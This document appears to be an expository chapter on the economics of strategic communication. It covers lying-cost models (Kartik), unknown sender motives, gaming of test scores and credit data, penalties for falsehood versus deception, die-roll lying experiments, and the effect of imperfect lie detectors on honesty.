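A sender may hold back from exaggerating even if it has no conscience and no auditor to fear, because someone might believe it. Suppose that talk is free but that with probability q the receiver is credulous and chooses the action a = m, taking the claim at face value. Otherwise the receiver is strategic and chooses a after discounting the claim. The sender's expected loss is

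(1 − q)(a − t − b)² + q(m − t − b)².

Dividing by 1 − q gives (a − t − b)² + k(m − t − b)², with k = q/(1 − q). The credulous receiver therefore has the same effect on the sender as a lying cost of intensity k, which is 1/4 if one receiver in five is credulous and 1 if half are. A biased sender wants a higher action than the truth warrants, but a credulous receiver would respond to a wild exaggeration with an action higher than even the sender wants.

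With credulous receivers, the truth is no longer the least costly claim. A sender facing a credulous receiver would like to say t + b, so it would exaggerate even if the strategic receiver already knew its type. If the highest type is 1 and b is at least 1, the least costly claim for every type is 1. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, all types then make that claim, and strategic receivers learn nothing. The figures in the table above therefore do not apply to the case with credulous receivers.

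If the scale has no limits, Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium in which every type t claims t + b/q. If b = 1/2 and one in ten receivers is credulous (q = 1/10), every claim is 5 too high. A strategic receiver subtracts 5 and learns the truth, while a credulous one chooses an action that is 5 too high. The rarer credulous receivers are, the more the sender has to exaggerate to separate its type from others, and the more each credulous receiver suffers.

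The sender also suffers if it faces a single receiver who may or may not be credulous. In the example its expected loss is 2.25. The loss would be only 0.225 if a strategic receiver knew the sender's type and the sender could choose its claim to suit a credulous one. But a financial analyst who addresses a whole market may care only about the average response. If one investor in ten is credulous and the analyst makes the same claim, t + 5, nine investors choose t and the tenth chooses t + 5. The average is t + 1/2, exactly what the analyst wants. Kartik and colleagues therefore argue that a bank may not choose to separate its research from its investment banking. If all investors were strategic, the bias would only make the bank's research less credible, and the bank would have reason to remove it. With credulous investors the bank profits from the bias, so regulators may have to require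 the separation.

### Which equilibrium to expect

In the table's pattern, low types separate and high types pool on the highest claim. Kartik does not rule out other equilibria in general, but he justifies selecting this pattern with a criterion that Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov proposed. The criterion requires that higher types never make lower claims than lower types do, and that the receiver never respond to a higher claim with a lower action. The receiver must also attribute a claim that no type was expected to make to the type with the most to gain from making it. Only equilibria with Kartik's pattern meet this criterion, except that the type exactly at the cutoff may behave differently.

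His two most general conclusions do not depend on it. When the truth is the least costly claim, no equilibrium on a limited scale separates all types. When k is high enough, every equilibrium is close to honest. The result for an unlimited scale is weaker because it shows only that an equilibrium with full revelation exists. Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that others can exist too, at least in special cases.

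Small lying costs can also help to choose among the equilibria of cheap talk. With no lying costs and b = 0.1, the equilibrium with "low" and "high" exists alongside another in which the receiver ignores every message and always chooses 1/2. The cheap-talk model itself does not rule out this uninformative equilibrium.

Now suppose that lying has a small cost, that all types make the same claim, and that the receiver responds with 1/2. Suppose also that the receiver never responds to a higher claim with a lower action. A sender of type 0 wants an action of 0.1, so 1/2 is much too high for it. If the common claim is above 0, this sender gains by telling the truth, because it avoids the lying cost and the response is no higher than 1/2. If the common claim is 0, a sender of type 1, which wants a higher action, gains by telling the truth, because it avoids the lying cost and the response is no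 lower than 1/2. The uninformative equilibrium therefore no longer exists, however small the cost is.

Chen and colleagues generalize this argument into a condition they call "no incentive to separate". The lowest type must do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if it could prove its type. With b = 0.1, a sender of type 0 loses 0.01 if the receiver knows its type, 0.16 in the uninformative equilibrium and 0.0025 in the one with two intervals, so only the two-interval equilibrium satisfies the condition. They prove that every equilibrium that survives as lying costs shrink to zero satisfies it. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies it. With b = 1/2, the only equilibrium is the uninformative one, and it satisfies the condition because the receiver's action is 1/2, exactly what type 0 wants.

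The proof covers only equilibria in which higher types make claims, and receive responses, at least as high as those of lower types. Chen and colleagues do not know whether the result holds without that restriction. The kind of cost also matters because, as Kartik notes, the option to burn a vanishing amount of money leaves every cheap-talk equilibrium possible in the limit. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar selection result without any lying cost. It shows that if both sides use only strategies that rise with the type or the message, and players repeatedly adjust to each other's behaviour, this process leads to a single informative equilibrium.

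These results all assume that the receiver knows how biased the sender is and how much lying costs it. With b = 1/2 and k = 1, a sender of type 0.3 claims 0.67, but an unbiased sender of type 0.67 would make the same claim. A receiver who does not know which kind of sender it faces, or who hears the claim in imprecise language, cannot tell how much to subtract.

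## When the receiver cannot undo the exaggeration

Investors often don't know how much a manager gains from exaggerating. For example, they may not know whether the manager's bonus depends on this quarter's share price. A high report may then come from a good firm or from a manager with a strong reason to exaggerate, and investors have to respond to both in the same way.

### Unknown motives

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this problem for company earnings in 2000. In their model, the market does not observe the manager's objective, so it cannot fully correct for the bias in the report (Nguyen 2015, *Reporting Bias*, slides on their paper).

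In a simple version of their model, the manager of a firm of type t makes a claim m and gets

ga − (c/2)(m − t)².

Here a is the share price, which equals investors' best estimate of t. The manager gains g for each unit increase in the price, but investors don't know g. The intensity of the lying cost is c (c/2 corresponds to Kartik's k). Let t and g be independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and 1 respectively and variances of 1. Claims have no upper limit.

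Suppose the price rises by β for each unit claimed. The manager exaggerates until the marginal cost, c(m − t), equals the marginal gain, βg, so

m = t + βg/c.

If g were 1 for every manager, investors would subtract β/c and learn t exactly. Because g varies, they can subtract only the average exaggeration, and the rest stays in the report as noise with variance β²/c². The best estimate of t rises by 1/(1 + β²/c²) for each unit increase in the report. In equilibrium this rate must equal β, which gives β = 0.68 when c = 1.

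A claim of 1.68 could then come from a firm of type 1 whose manager gains the average amount from a higher price, a firm of type 1.68 whose manager gains nothing from one, or a firm of type 0.32 whose manager gains twice the average. Investors set a price of 0.68 in all three cases. On average, the reports leave 32 per cent of the variance of t unresolved.

When the receiver knows the motive and claims have no upper limit, any positive lying cost can be enough for full revelation. The size of the cost matters when the receiver cannot undo the exaggeration. The unresolved share is then 1 per cent at a lying cost of c = 10 and 80 per cent at c = 0.1.

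Telling investors more about managers' motives makes reports more informative but also more exaggerated. If the variance of g falls from 1 to 1/4, the unresolved share falls from 32 to 15 per cent, while the average exaggeration rises from 0.68 to 0.85. As *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains, the price reacts more strongly to reports when investors are less uncertain about motives, so managers gain more by exaggerating. A regulator who looked only at exaggeration could wrongly conclude that disclosing managers' pay had made reporting worse.

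The option to exaggerate can even benefit the manager, because she can raise the price when she gains most from it and leave it unchanged when she gains little. She does better on average than in a market that ignores reports if the standard deviation of g is larger than its mean. In the example the two are equal, so she does equally well in either market.

### Skill at gaming a measure

Senders can also differ in how easily they exaggerate. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's natural action from her gaming ability. Her natural action is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and her gaming ability determines how much it costs her to exceed that action. A student's natural action might be the test score she would get without coaching, and her gaming ability might depend on whether her parents can pay for coaching.

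Suppose a student's payoff falls by d²/(2g) when she raises her score by d above its natural level t, where g is her gaming ability, and the college raises its assessment by β for each extra point. She then adds βg points, for a score of t + βg. The manager with c = 1 would claim the same amount, so the college faces the same problem as the investors.

Higher stakes make the score more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural score. If employers start using the same test and the stakes double, students add 2βg points instead of βg. The equilibrium β falls to 0.5, and the unresolved share of the variance rises from 32 to 50 per cent. Frankel and Kartik describe this as an externality, because each new user of a measure can make it less informative for those who already rely on it.

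Coaching does this damage only because it raises some students' scores more than others'. If it raised every score by the same amount, the college could subtract that amount and lose no information.

### Reacting less than the evidence warrants

Suppose the college bases its first rule on scores from before the test counted for admission. Students had no reason to inflate those scores, so the college sets β = 1. Students respond with coaching, and when the college re-estimates β from the new scores, it gets 0.5. Students then get less coaching, and the next estimate rises to 0.8. Coaching increases again, and the estimate falls to 0.61. The estimates settle at 0.68, where the rule is the best one for the scores it produces.

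Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that the college can do better still by committing to a lower sensitivity than this. In their example, which has the same variances, the best β is 0.59.

| Sensitivity β | Best sensitivity for the resulting scores | College's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the test) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |
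| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

In every row of the table, the college subtracts the average effect of coaching from the scores. Even so, taking differences in scores at face value is as bad as ignoring the test.

At β = 0.68, all of the error comes from information missing from the scores. Lowering β slightly makes students game less, so the scores become more informative. The college then underreacts to the scores, but a small underreaction near the best response adds almost no error. At β = 0.59, underreaction accounts for 0.031 of the error and missing information for 0.258.

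This works only if the college can commit. Once students have taken the test, the college would like to use 0.74. If students expected that, they would get more coaching and the outcome would return to 0.68. Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that gives credit data less weight than the evidence warrants loses out to its rivals, as does a college that does this with test scores. Frankel and Kartik therefore see a possible role for government in markets with many small receivers, while a dominant search engine could adopt a less sensitive rule on its own.

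Commitment reduces the error by only 9 per cent in this example, but it also cuts the cost of coaching by a quarter. Commitment can reduce the error far more when gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated, as they may be if the sellers who buy fake reviews also have the worst products. In an extreme case, the rule the college would reach by re-estimating is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect.

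A college may value gaming ability itself, since a student who prepares well for one test may do the same for the next. If gaming ability has a weight above 0.38 in what the college wants to predict, and the natural score has the remaining weight, the college should instead react more strongly than at the fixed point. A firm that benefits directly from the effort its workers put into an evaluation task may also want a steeper rule. Frankel and Kartik compare only linear rules and leave open which rule would be best if other shapes were allowed.

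*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) shows that an intermediary can sometimes replace commitment. For example, a credit bureau might observe several features of a borrower and give the lender a single score. The best score puts too little weight on some features, which discourages borrowers from distorting them, and too much on others, so that it is right on average. The lender does better with this score than with the features themselves, because if it saw every feature, it would react to each one as strongly as the evidence warranted, and borrowers would distort them more. A score based on one feature would not help, because the lender could rescale it.

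These losses do not arise only because the models use linear strategies. Ball proves that if borrowers differ in their ability to distort every feature and every combination of features, a lender who sees all the features cannot learn the borrower's quality exactly in any equilibrium, linear or not.

### When an honest claim misleads

When the receiver does not know the sender's motives, a higher lying cost makes reports more informative. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, show that it can make them less informative if the language is too imprecise to express the truth. They build on Sobel's distinction between lying and deception and give each its own penalty. The law often separates the two as well. The US securities regulator can punish a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, while damages at trial typically depend on the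 loss that the misstatement caused.

Consider a job applicant of ability t. An honest account of her grades, degrees and past jobs would suggest an ability of t + x, where x is language noise. For an applicant whose record flatters her, x is positive. She knows both t and x, makes a claim m, and gets

a − (c/2)(m − t − x)² − (e/2)(a − t)²,

where a is the employer's estimate of her ability. The first penalty, with weight c, is for departing from the honest account. The second, with weight e, is for leaving the employer with a wrong estimate. Bertomeu and Cheynel also allow for a sender who is unsure of t, in which case the second penalty depends on her own best estimate.

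They look for an equilibrium in which the employer's estimate is a linear function of the claim, a = β₀ + βm. The applicant's best claim then satisfies

β − c(m − t − x) − eβ(a − t) = 0,

and solving for m gives

m = constant + ((c + eβ)t + cx) / (c + eβ²).

Her claim therefore responds to the noise x only c/(c + eβ) times as much as it responds to her ability. The employer's estimate must also be correct given such claims. If D is 1 plus the variance of x divided by the variance of t, this requires

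eβ² + (cD − e)β − c = 0.

The equation has one positive solution. The employer's estimates are right on average, so the term with e in the condition for the best claim averages to zero, and the average exaggeration, the gap between the claim and the honest account, is β/c.

The table uses e = 1 and a variance of 1 for both x and t, so D = 2. It also assumes that x has a mean of zero.

| Penalty for falsehood c | Sensitivity β | Average exaggeration | Unresolved share of variance | Applicant's expected penalties |
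|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 1% | 4.18 |

If misleading carried no penalty, half of the variance would remain at any c, because the applicant would have no reason to separate her ability from the noise in her record. A higher c would reduce only the exaggeration. When misleading is penalised, she wants to correct the record, but a high penalty for falsehood (a high c) discourages her from doing so. She passes on 95 per cent of the noise at c = 10 and only 10 per cent at c = 0.1.

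This is why a tiny lying cost leads to nearly full revelation. The applicant can remove the noise with almost no penalty, and she does so because it would mislead the employer. The penalty for misleading does not limit her average exaggeration, because the employer predicts it and subtracts it. Only c limits it, and when c is small she has to exaggerate a lot before the marginal cost matches the marginal gain. The lying cost of the average exaggeration is (c/2)(β/c)² = β²/(2c), which grows without bound as c approaches zero. At c = 0.01, the average exaggeration is 99 and her expected penalties are 49.

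When c is exactly 0, nothing ties the claim to the record, and the linear equilibrium conveys no information. The applicant can then reveal only which interval her record falls in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Bertomeu and Cheynel do not recommend near-zero penalties for falsehood, partly because a sender in that position would probably refuse to communicate if she could.

### Which penalties to use

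They advise punishing misleading heavily and falsehood moderately. When e is very large, the applicant removes nearly all the noise, and her expected penalties approach 1/(2c) + c Var(x)/2. The first term is the penalty for her predictable exaggeration, and the second is the penalty for departing from the record in order to correct it. The sum is smallest when c equals 1 divided by the standard deviation of x, which is 1 in the example. With e = 100 and c = 1, only 0.01 per cent of the variance remains and her expected penalties are 0.99, compared with 4.18 at e = 1 and c = 0.1, where the employer learns less.

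Even a moderate penalty for falsehood helps the applicant only if the language is good enough. With a very large e and no penalty, she could communicate in many narrow intervals, and her expected loss would be 0.89, slightly less than the limit of 1 with the best c. The penalty starts to help her when the standard deviation of t exceeds about 1.13 times that of x.

Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a third penalty, for claims that are both false and misleading:

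(j/2)(m − t − x)(a − t).

This term raises the total when the claim and the employer's estimate are wrong in the same direction, and lowers it when they are wrong in opposite directions. With c = 1, e = 100 and j = 20, the applicant's expected penalties fall to 0.004, while 0.8 per cent of the variance remains. As e rises further, with j at its highest permitted value of 2√(ce), both numbers approach zero. The paper uses this scheme to make the point that an exaggeration which fools nobody should be penalised less than one which also misleads, and does not intend it as a literal schedule of fines.

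All of these recommendations rely on the penalty for misleading, which is the harder one to enforce because somebody must eventually learn enough about t to tell how wrong the receiver was. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that if the enforcer sees only the claim and what an honest account would have been, this penalty has no effect and the sender passes on all the noise. A court that cannot separate a misstatement's effect from other causes of a loss may be in nearly the same position.

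Unknown motives also weaken the case for a low penalty for falsehood. Suppose the applicant's gain from a higher estimate has a variance of 1, as the manager's did. At e = 1 and c = 0.1, 38 per cent of the uncertainty, measured as variance, remains instead of 1 per cent. Lowering c further raises this share towards half. (In the paper's proof, all of the uncertainty returns in this limit, but the paper's own formulas give half for these values.) A very large e still leads to nearly full revelation, and the best c depends only on the average motive.

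### Other equilibria and limited scales

In a second linear equilibrium, the employer treats higher claims as worse news. At c = 0.1, the applicant would prefer this equilibrium because her expected cost would be only 0.62, but the employer would learn almost nothing. This equilibrium is unlikely to arise if the employer starts out either trusting or ignoring claims, because repeated adjustment by both sides then leads to the equilibrium in the table.

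Bertomeu and Cheynel also prove that, when both penalties are positive, only the linear equilibria meet certain regularity conditions. These include a response that rises continuously with the claim and a single best claim for every sender. Equilibria that violate these conditions might still exist, and Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether they could be more efficient.

The assumption that claims have no upper limit matters more for the result with a tiny lying cost than for the recommended policy. At c = 0.1, the average claim is about nine standard deviations of ability above the truth, which is more than any transcript allows. If there were a top grade, most applicants would claim it, as they do in Kartik's model when k is low, and the employer could not tell them apart. Under the recommended policy, with c = 1 and a large e, the average exaggeration is about one standard deviation,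 though the best applicants' claims could still exceed the top grade.

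## How large lying costs are in experiments with people

In Kartik's model, every sender has the same lying cost, which rises with the square of the exaggeration. Experimenters have tested assumptions of this kind by giving people a reason to lie and no reason to fear punishment. Many people still tell the truth, but lying costs vary greatly between people and depend partly on how suspicious the claim looks.

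### Reporting a private die roll

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the number on a computer. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (a franc was worth about $0.80), and a 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the students could roll again as often as they liked. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but the experimenters could measure lying in the group as a whole because honest students would report each number about one time in six.

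| Francs claimed | If all were honest | First time (389 students) | Second time (111 students) | No die, free choice (34 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 27% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 17% | 35% | 52% | 85% |

First-time students claimed 3.52 francs on average. Honest reports would have averaged 2.50, so the students took about 40 per cent of the extra money they could have gained by all claiming 5 francs.

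If nobody claimed 0 falsely, the 6.4 per cent who claimed it were the honest students who had rolled a 6. Since one roll in six is a 6, honest students made up about six times that share, or about 39 per cent. At most 22 per cent of students can have had no lying cost, because such students would always claim 5, and some of those who claimed 5 had really rolled it. The remaining students lied only in some cases, or by less than they could have.

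The claims of 4 are hard to reconcile with a lying cost that depends only on the size of the lie. If the cost is the same for every lie, a student who lies at all should claim 5. With Kartik's quadratic cost, a student who gains one franc per point would exaggerate by 1/(2k) points whatever she rolled, up to the limit of 5. If this is 2 points, for example, she claims 4 only when her roll was worth 2, because she would claim 5 with a roll worth 4. Whatever the amount of exaggeration, such a student claims 4 at most one time in six, so mixing students with different lying costs cannot raise the share of 4s above a sixth. The observed share was 27 per cent.

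Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these students were disguising their lies, since a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5. They asked 41 people who had never taken part to predict the reports. On average, they expected 17 per cent to claim 4, about what honest reporting would produce, and 28 per cent to claim 5. Modesty could be another reason to stop at 4. In a version without a die, 34 students chose their own payoff, and four of them, about one in eight, took 4 francs instead of 5. In the main version, about a third of the students who were not honest claimed 4, so modesty probably explains only some of these claims.

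Tripling the payoffs did not significantly change the reports, and neither did paying 4.90 francs for a 4, almost as much as for a 5. In another version, students took their money from an envelope of coins and dropped the rest into a box, so that nobody could link a claim to a person. They claimed about as much as students whose envelopes the experimenters could trace.

Experience did change what students reported. Among those who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 rose from 52 to 77 per cent, and only an estimated 27 per cent were honest the second time. Not all later studies agree. *The truth about lies* (2019), which combines 565 experiments on die rolls, coin flips, self-marked tests and sender-receiver games, describes the findings on when people are dishonest as partly contradictory.

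### Being honest and looking honest

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies that used a die roll or something similar, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took only 23 per cent of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical task that pays between nothing and $1, honest people would earn 50 cents on average, while the actual participants earned 62 cents. People who reported more than once claimed somewhat less than others, the opposite of what happened in Zurich.

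The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, but raising it by $1 changed the share of it that people took by at most half a percentage point. This would be surprising if the lying cost were a fixed sum of money, because a large enough gain should then outweigh it. Perhaps a bigger gain also makes the lie feel worse, or most people have either a very high lying cost or almost none. A manager may gain far more than $50 by overstating profits, so the studies cannot show whether the pattern would hold there.

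Many explanations fit the combined data, so Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to separate them. In one, each participant drew a chip from an envelope in private and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The share of chips worth £10 was 10 per cent for one group of 146 participants and 60 per cent for another group of 328. The expected number of £4 draws was about 131 in each group, but only 80 people in the first group and 43 in the second reported £4. If nobody who drew £10 reported £4, about 39 per cent of those who drew £4 lied in the first group and 67 per cent in the second.

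A person who draws £4 can gain £6 by claiming £10 in either group, so a lying cost that depends only on the truth and the claim cannot explain the difference between the groups, whatever its shape. But a claim of £10 is much more plausible in the second group, where most chips are worth £10. By the same estimate, 78 per cent of the people who claimed £10 in the first group were lying, compared with 31 per cent in the second. Someone who cares what others infer from her claim therefore has less to lose by lying in the second group.

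Abeler and colleagues find that a simple model with two costs reproduces both the older data and their own. A person who makes a claim gets

amount claimed − c (if she lied) − s × Pr(lied | claim),

where c is a fixed cost of lying and s measures how much she minds being suspected. An honest person who claims £10 also bears the second cost, because others cannot tell that she is honest. Take someone with c = £3 and s = £5 who has drawn £4. In the first group, lying would cost her 3 + 5 × 0.78 = £6.90, more than the £6 she would gain. In the second it would cost £4.55, so she lies.

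In another experiment, participants drew chips with ten different values, some from a real envelope and others on a computer that recorded the draw. The computer group exaggerated significantly less, although the payment procedure prevented the researchers from linking a report to a named person. This is compatible with the Zurich experiment with envelopes of coins, where anonymity had no effect, because the true roll there was invisible in both versions and participants could disguise a lie by claiming a 4. When the computer had recorded a 2, the researchers could tell that such a claim was a lie, even without knowing who had made it.

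Abeler and colleagues also tested whether people lie because they think others do. They led one group to expect that 41 per cent of participants would report the high payoff and another to expect 62 per cent. In the first group 55 per cent then reported it, and in the second 49 per cent, which is not a significant difference. With 340 participants, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 15 percentage points.

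Only two of the models they considered survived every test, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. The tests show less clearly whether the cost of being dishonest grows with the size of the lie. In the experiment with £4 and £10 chips, every lie gains £6, so a fixed cost and one that rises with the gain have the same effect. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) also combine the two motives, but in their model the lying cost depends on the material gain. In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's *Lies in Disguise* (2016), a theoretical paper on the Zurich experiment, people mind being suspected of a big lie more than of a small one. This assumption also produces a mixture of honest people, partial liars and full liars.

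If lying has a fixed cost, Kartik's result that almost everyone exaggerates may not hold, because the gain from a small exaggeration is less than the cost. The cost also varies so much from person to person that a receiver can't correct for exaggeration by discounting every claim by the same amount. In the Zurich experiment, only about half of the claims of 5 can have been true. A receiver who subtracted the average exaggeration would have been too harsh on the honest students and too lenient with the others. Investors make the same mistake when they don't know a manager's motives.

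Because senders care about appearances, k depends partly on how common high types are. When they are more common, a false claim to be one attracts less suspicion, so k is lower. A modeller who estimated k where high types were rare would therefore predict too little lying where they are common.

### Lies that harm someone

In most of these studies, the money comes from the experimenter, but in the game used in Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), the liar gains at another participant's expense. The sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more and tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which one it is. The receiver then chooses. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, summarise the results as showing that people lied mainly when they gained a lot or the receiver lost little, and argue that guilt can account for this but a fixed cost of lying cannot.

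A sender may also tell the truth because she doesn't want the outcome that the lie would bring. If she would refuse to gain $1 at a cost of $10 to a stranger even when no lie was needed, we learn little about her lying cost when she refuses to lie for it. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik raised this objection in a 2009 reply, arguing that Gneezy's results are consistent with a population in which some people never lie and the others lie whenever they prefer the resulting outcome. To isolate the lying cost, researchers have to know how many people would choose the same outcome if no lie were needed.

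The die-roll studies do not clearly show that harm to another person affects how much people lie. In one version of the Zurich experiment, any part of the 5 francs that a student did not claim went to another participant. In that version 53 per cent of students claimed 4 or 5, compared with 68 per cent in the standard version run in the same sessions, but with about 80 students in each version the difference in reports was not statistically significant. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen studies in which another participant bore the loss, and behaviour in these was very similar to that in the other studies.

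### Deceiving without a lie

In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) compared lies with other ways to deceive, in three online experiments with 3,615 people in the UK. A computer picks one of 20 segments on a wheel, 11 red and 9 blue. The sender sees the colour of 14 of them, 6 red and 8 blue. The receiver sees only the sender's message, guesses the colour of the picked segment, and earns £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. The sender earns £2 if the receiver guesses red and £1 if the receiver guesses blue.

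Senders who see blue choose between "The segment is blue" and one alternative. For some senders, the alternative is a direct lie, "The segment is red". For others, it is one of three evasions, which are to claim not to know the colour, to say that the segment was more likely to be red than blue (which is true of the wheel), or to send a blank message. The computer sends a truthful message for all other senders, and when the colour is hidden from them, that message is one of the three evasions. A receiver who gets an evasive message therefore cannot tell whether the sender knew the colour.

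About half of the senders deceived the receiver. After adjusting for senders' beliefs and background, Alempaki and colleagues estimate that senders were 13 percentage points more likely to use the partial truth than the direct lie, and 12.5 points more likely to use silence. Feigned ignorance was not significantly more common than the direct lie. Under Sobel's definitions, feigned ignorance is also a lie, while the partial truth and silence deceive without lying. The differences among the partial truth, silence and feigned ignorance are less certain, because they are significant only after adjusting for how many other senders each person expected to deceive.

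Forty-six per cent of senders told the truth when they could have deceived the receiver by staying silent, so avoiding a false statement was clearly not their only concern. They behaved as if they faced one penalty for misleading and another for falsehood, as in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model. Some of them may just have been unwilling to gain £1 at the receiver's expense, so Hurkens and Kartik's objection applies here too.

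In a second experiment, senders knew that the receiver would later find out whether they had seen the colour. Deception was 8.5 percentage points less common overall than in the first, and silence fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Alempaki and colleagues ran this experiment seven weeks later with different people, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The partial truth was still about 11 points more common than the direct lie, even though both would now be exposed.

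### Why people communicate more than theory predicts

If people cared only about money, every sender who saw blue would deceive, and receivers would guess blue after the deceptive message. Actual senders revealed more than this, and many receivers believed them, a pattern economists call overcommunication. It could arise because people prefer to be honest or because they fail to think through what the other side will do.

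Most senders in these experiments knew that deception would pay. On average, they expected considerably more guesses of red after the deceptive message than after the truth, so those who told the truth gave up money they expected to earn by deceiving.

Receivers seem to have been partly naive. Alempaki and colleagues found that receivers were about 13 percentage points less likely to guess red after the partial truth than after the direct claim, and 23 to 25 points less likely after feigned ignorance or silence. They conclude that receivers take messages at face value. This fits earlier experiments, including one by Cai and Wang (2006) in which receivers trusted senders too much.

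But some of this trust was justified. Suppose a share d of the senders who see blue deceive. The probability that the segment is red is then 6/(6 + 8d) after "The segment is red" and 5/(6 + 8d) after an evasion, because one of the six hidden segments is blue. If d is 60 per cent, these probabilities are 56 and 46 per cent, so a receiver who reasons correctly guesses red after the direct claim and blue after an evasion. The difference between receivers' responses to the partial truth and to silence is better evidence of naivety. For the same d, red is equally likely after either, yet receivers guessed red about 13 percentage points more often when the message mentioned red.

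The sender here always wants the receiver to guess red, so each receiver who takes the message literally makes deception more profitable. In Kartik and colleagues' model, by contrast, credulous receivers can restrain the sender.

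## Lies that are detected only some of the time

The receivers in these experiments had only the message to judge by. Outside the laboratory, an auditor, a fact-checker or the speaker's own nervousness may expose some lies but not others. Exposure can lead to punishment, which works like the lying costs already described. It can also change what the receiver believes, which affects how much senders lie even without punishment.

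### Audits as a lying cost

Suppose an auditor checks a fraction q of reports after the receiver has acted, and anyone who lied in a checked report pays a fine F. For a sender who cares only about its average payoff, lying then costs qF. A fine of 10 with one report in ten audited therefore has the same effect as the penalty of 1 that stopped all lying in the two-type example.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, knowing the audit probability and the penalty rate on hidden income. She hides some income whenever the audit probability times the penalty rate is below the tax rate. If the tax rate is 30 per cent and an evader who is caught pays 60 per cent of the hidden income instead, the tax office has to audit half of all returns to get taxpayers to declare all their income.

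The chance of being caught and the size of the fine can also depend on how the sender words the lie. In *Vague Lies*, Drugov and Troya Martinez model a seller who advises customers on a complex product such as insurance. Biased advice raises both the seller's revenue and its expected fine. Vaguer advice makes it harder for the authority to convict the seller but raises the expected fine after a conviction.

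### What an unflagged claim is worth

Now let the detector report before the receiver decides, and let there be no fine. In the product example, one claim in three is true and the receiver approves if it believes the claim with probability at least 1/2. Suppose every sender says "it works", and the detector flags a false claim with probability q and never flags a true one. An unflagged claim is then true with probability

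(1/3) / (1/3 + (2/3)(1 − q)) = 1 / (3 − 2q).

This is 1/3 when q is 0 and reaches the approval threshold when q is 1/2. When q is at least 1/2, the receiver approves every unflagged claim. A sender with a bad product has no reason to be honest, because the receiver would certainly reject the product if the sender admitted it was bad, and a flagged lie leads to nothing worse than rejection.

When the detector catches half of all lies (q = 1/2), senders win approval with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3, the same as with commitment. The receiver is right two thirds of the time, no more often than if it rejected everything. As q rises from 1/2 to 1, the approval rate falls to 1/3 and the receiver's decisions become fully accurate. A sender that cannot commit would therefore do best with a detector that catches exactly half of its lies.

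Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, point out that when a detector flags lies with probability q and never flags the truth, even a constant message reveals something, and what it reveals depends on the message. If every sender said "it doesn't work", a flag would prove that the product works. When q is below 1/2, a sender with a good product can win approval only by saying that it doesn't work and being flagged.

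### Full honesty with a weak detector

When sender and receiver have partly shared interests, a detector that misses most lies can be enough for full honesty. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov 2019) adds a lie detector to Crawford and Sobel's model. The receiver's ideal action is again t and the sender's is t + b, with squared losses. The sender claims "my type is m". If the claim is false, the receiver sees a flag with probability q, but the flag does not reveal the true type.

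Suppose all senders tell the truth and the receiver believes every unflagged claim. If it sees a flag on a claim below 1/2, it chooses the action 1, and if it sees one on a claim of 1/2 or more, it chooses 0. A liar therefore gambles between the action m and an action Y that is at least 1/2 away from m. The type with the most to gain from the gamble is the one whose ideal action equals the gamble's average, qY + (1 − q)m. Even this type expects to lose q(1 − q)(Y − m)², the variance of the gamble, which is at least q(1 − q)/4. Honesty costs b², so nobody lies if

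q(1 − q)/4 ≥ b².

With b = 0.1, this holds for any q between 0.042 and 0.958. If q = 0.1, a sender of type 0.4 that claimed 0.5 would get its ideal action and lose nothing with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the receiver would choose 0 and the sender would lose 0.25. The average loss from lying is therefore 0.025, which is more than the 0.01 the sender would lose by being honest.

Solving the condition for q gives a lowest detection probability of 1/2 − √(1 − 16b²)/2. Balbuzanov proves that no other response to flags can make it lower. If the receiver switches from 1 to 0 at a claim of 2b instead of 1/2, the upper limit rises slightly, to 1/2 + √(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)/2.

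| Bias b | Lowest q for full honesty | Highest q below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.984 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If b is above 1/4, full honesty is impossible unless the detector catches every lie.

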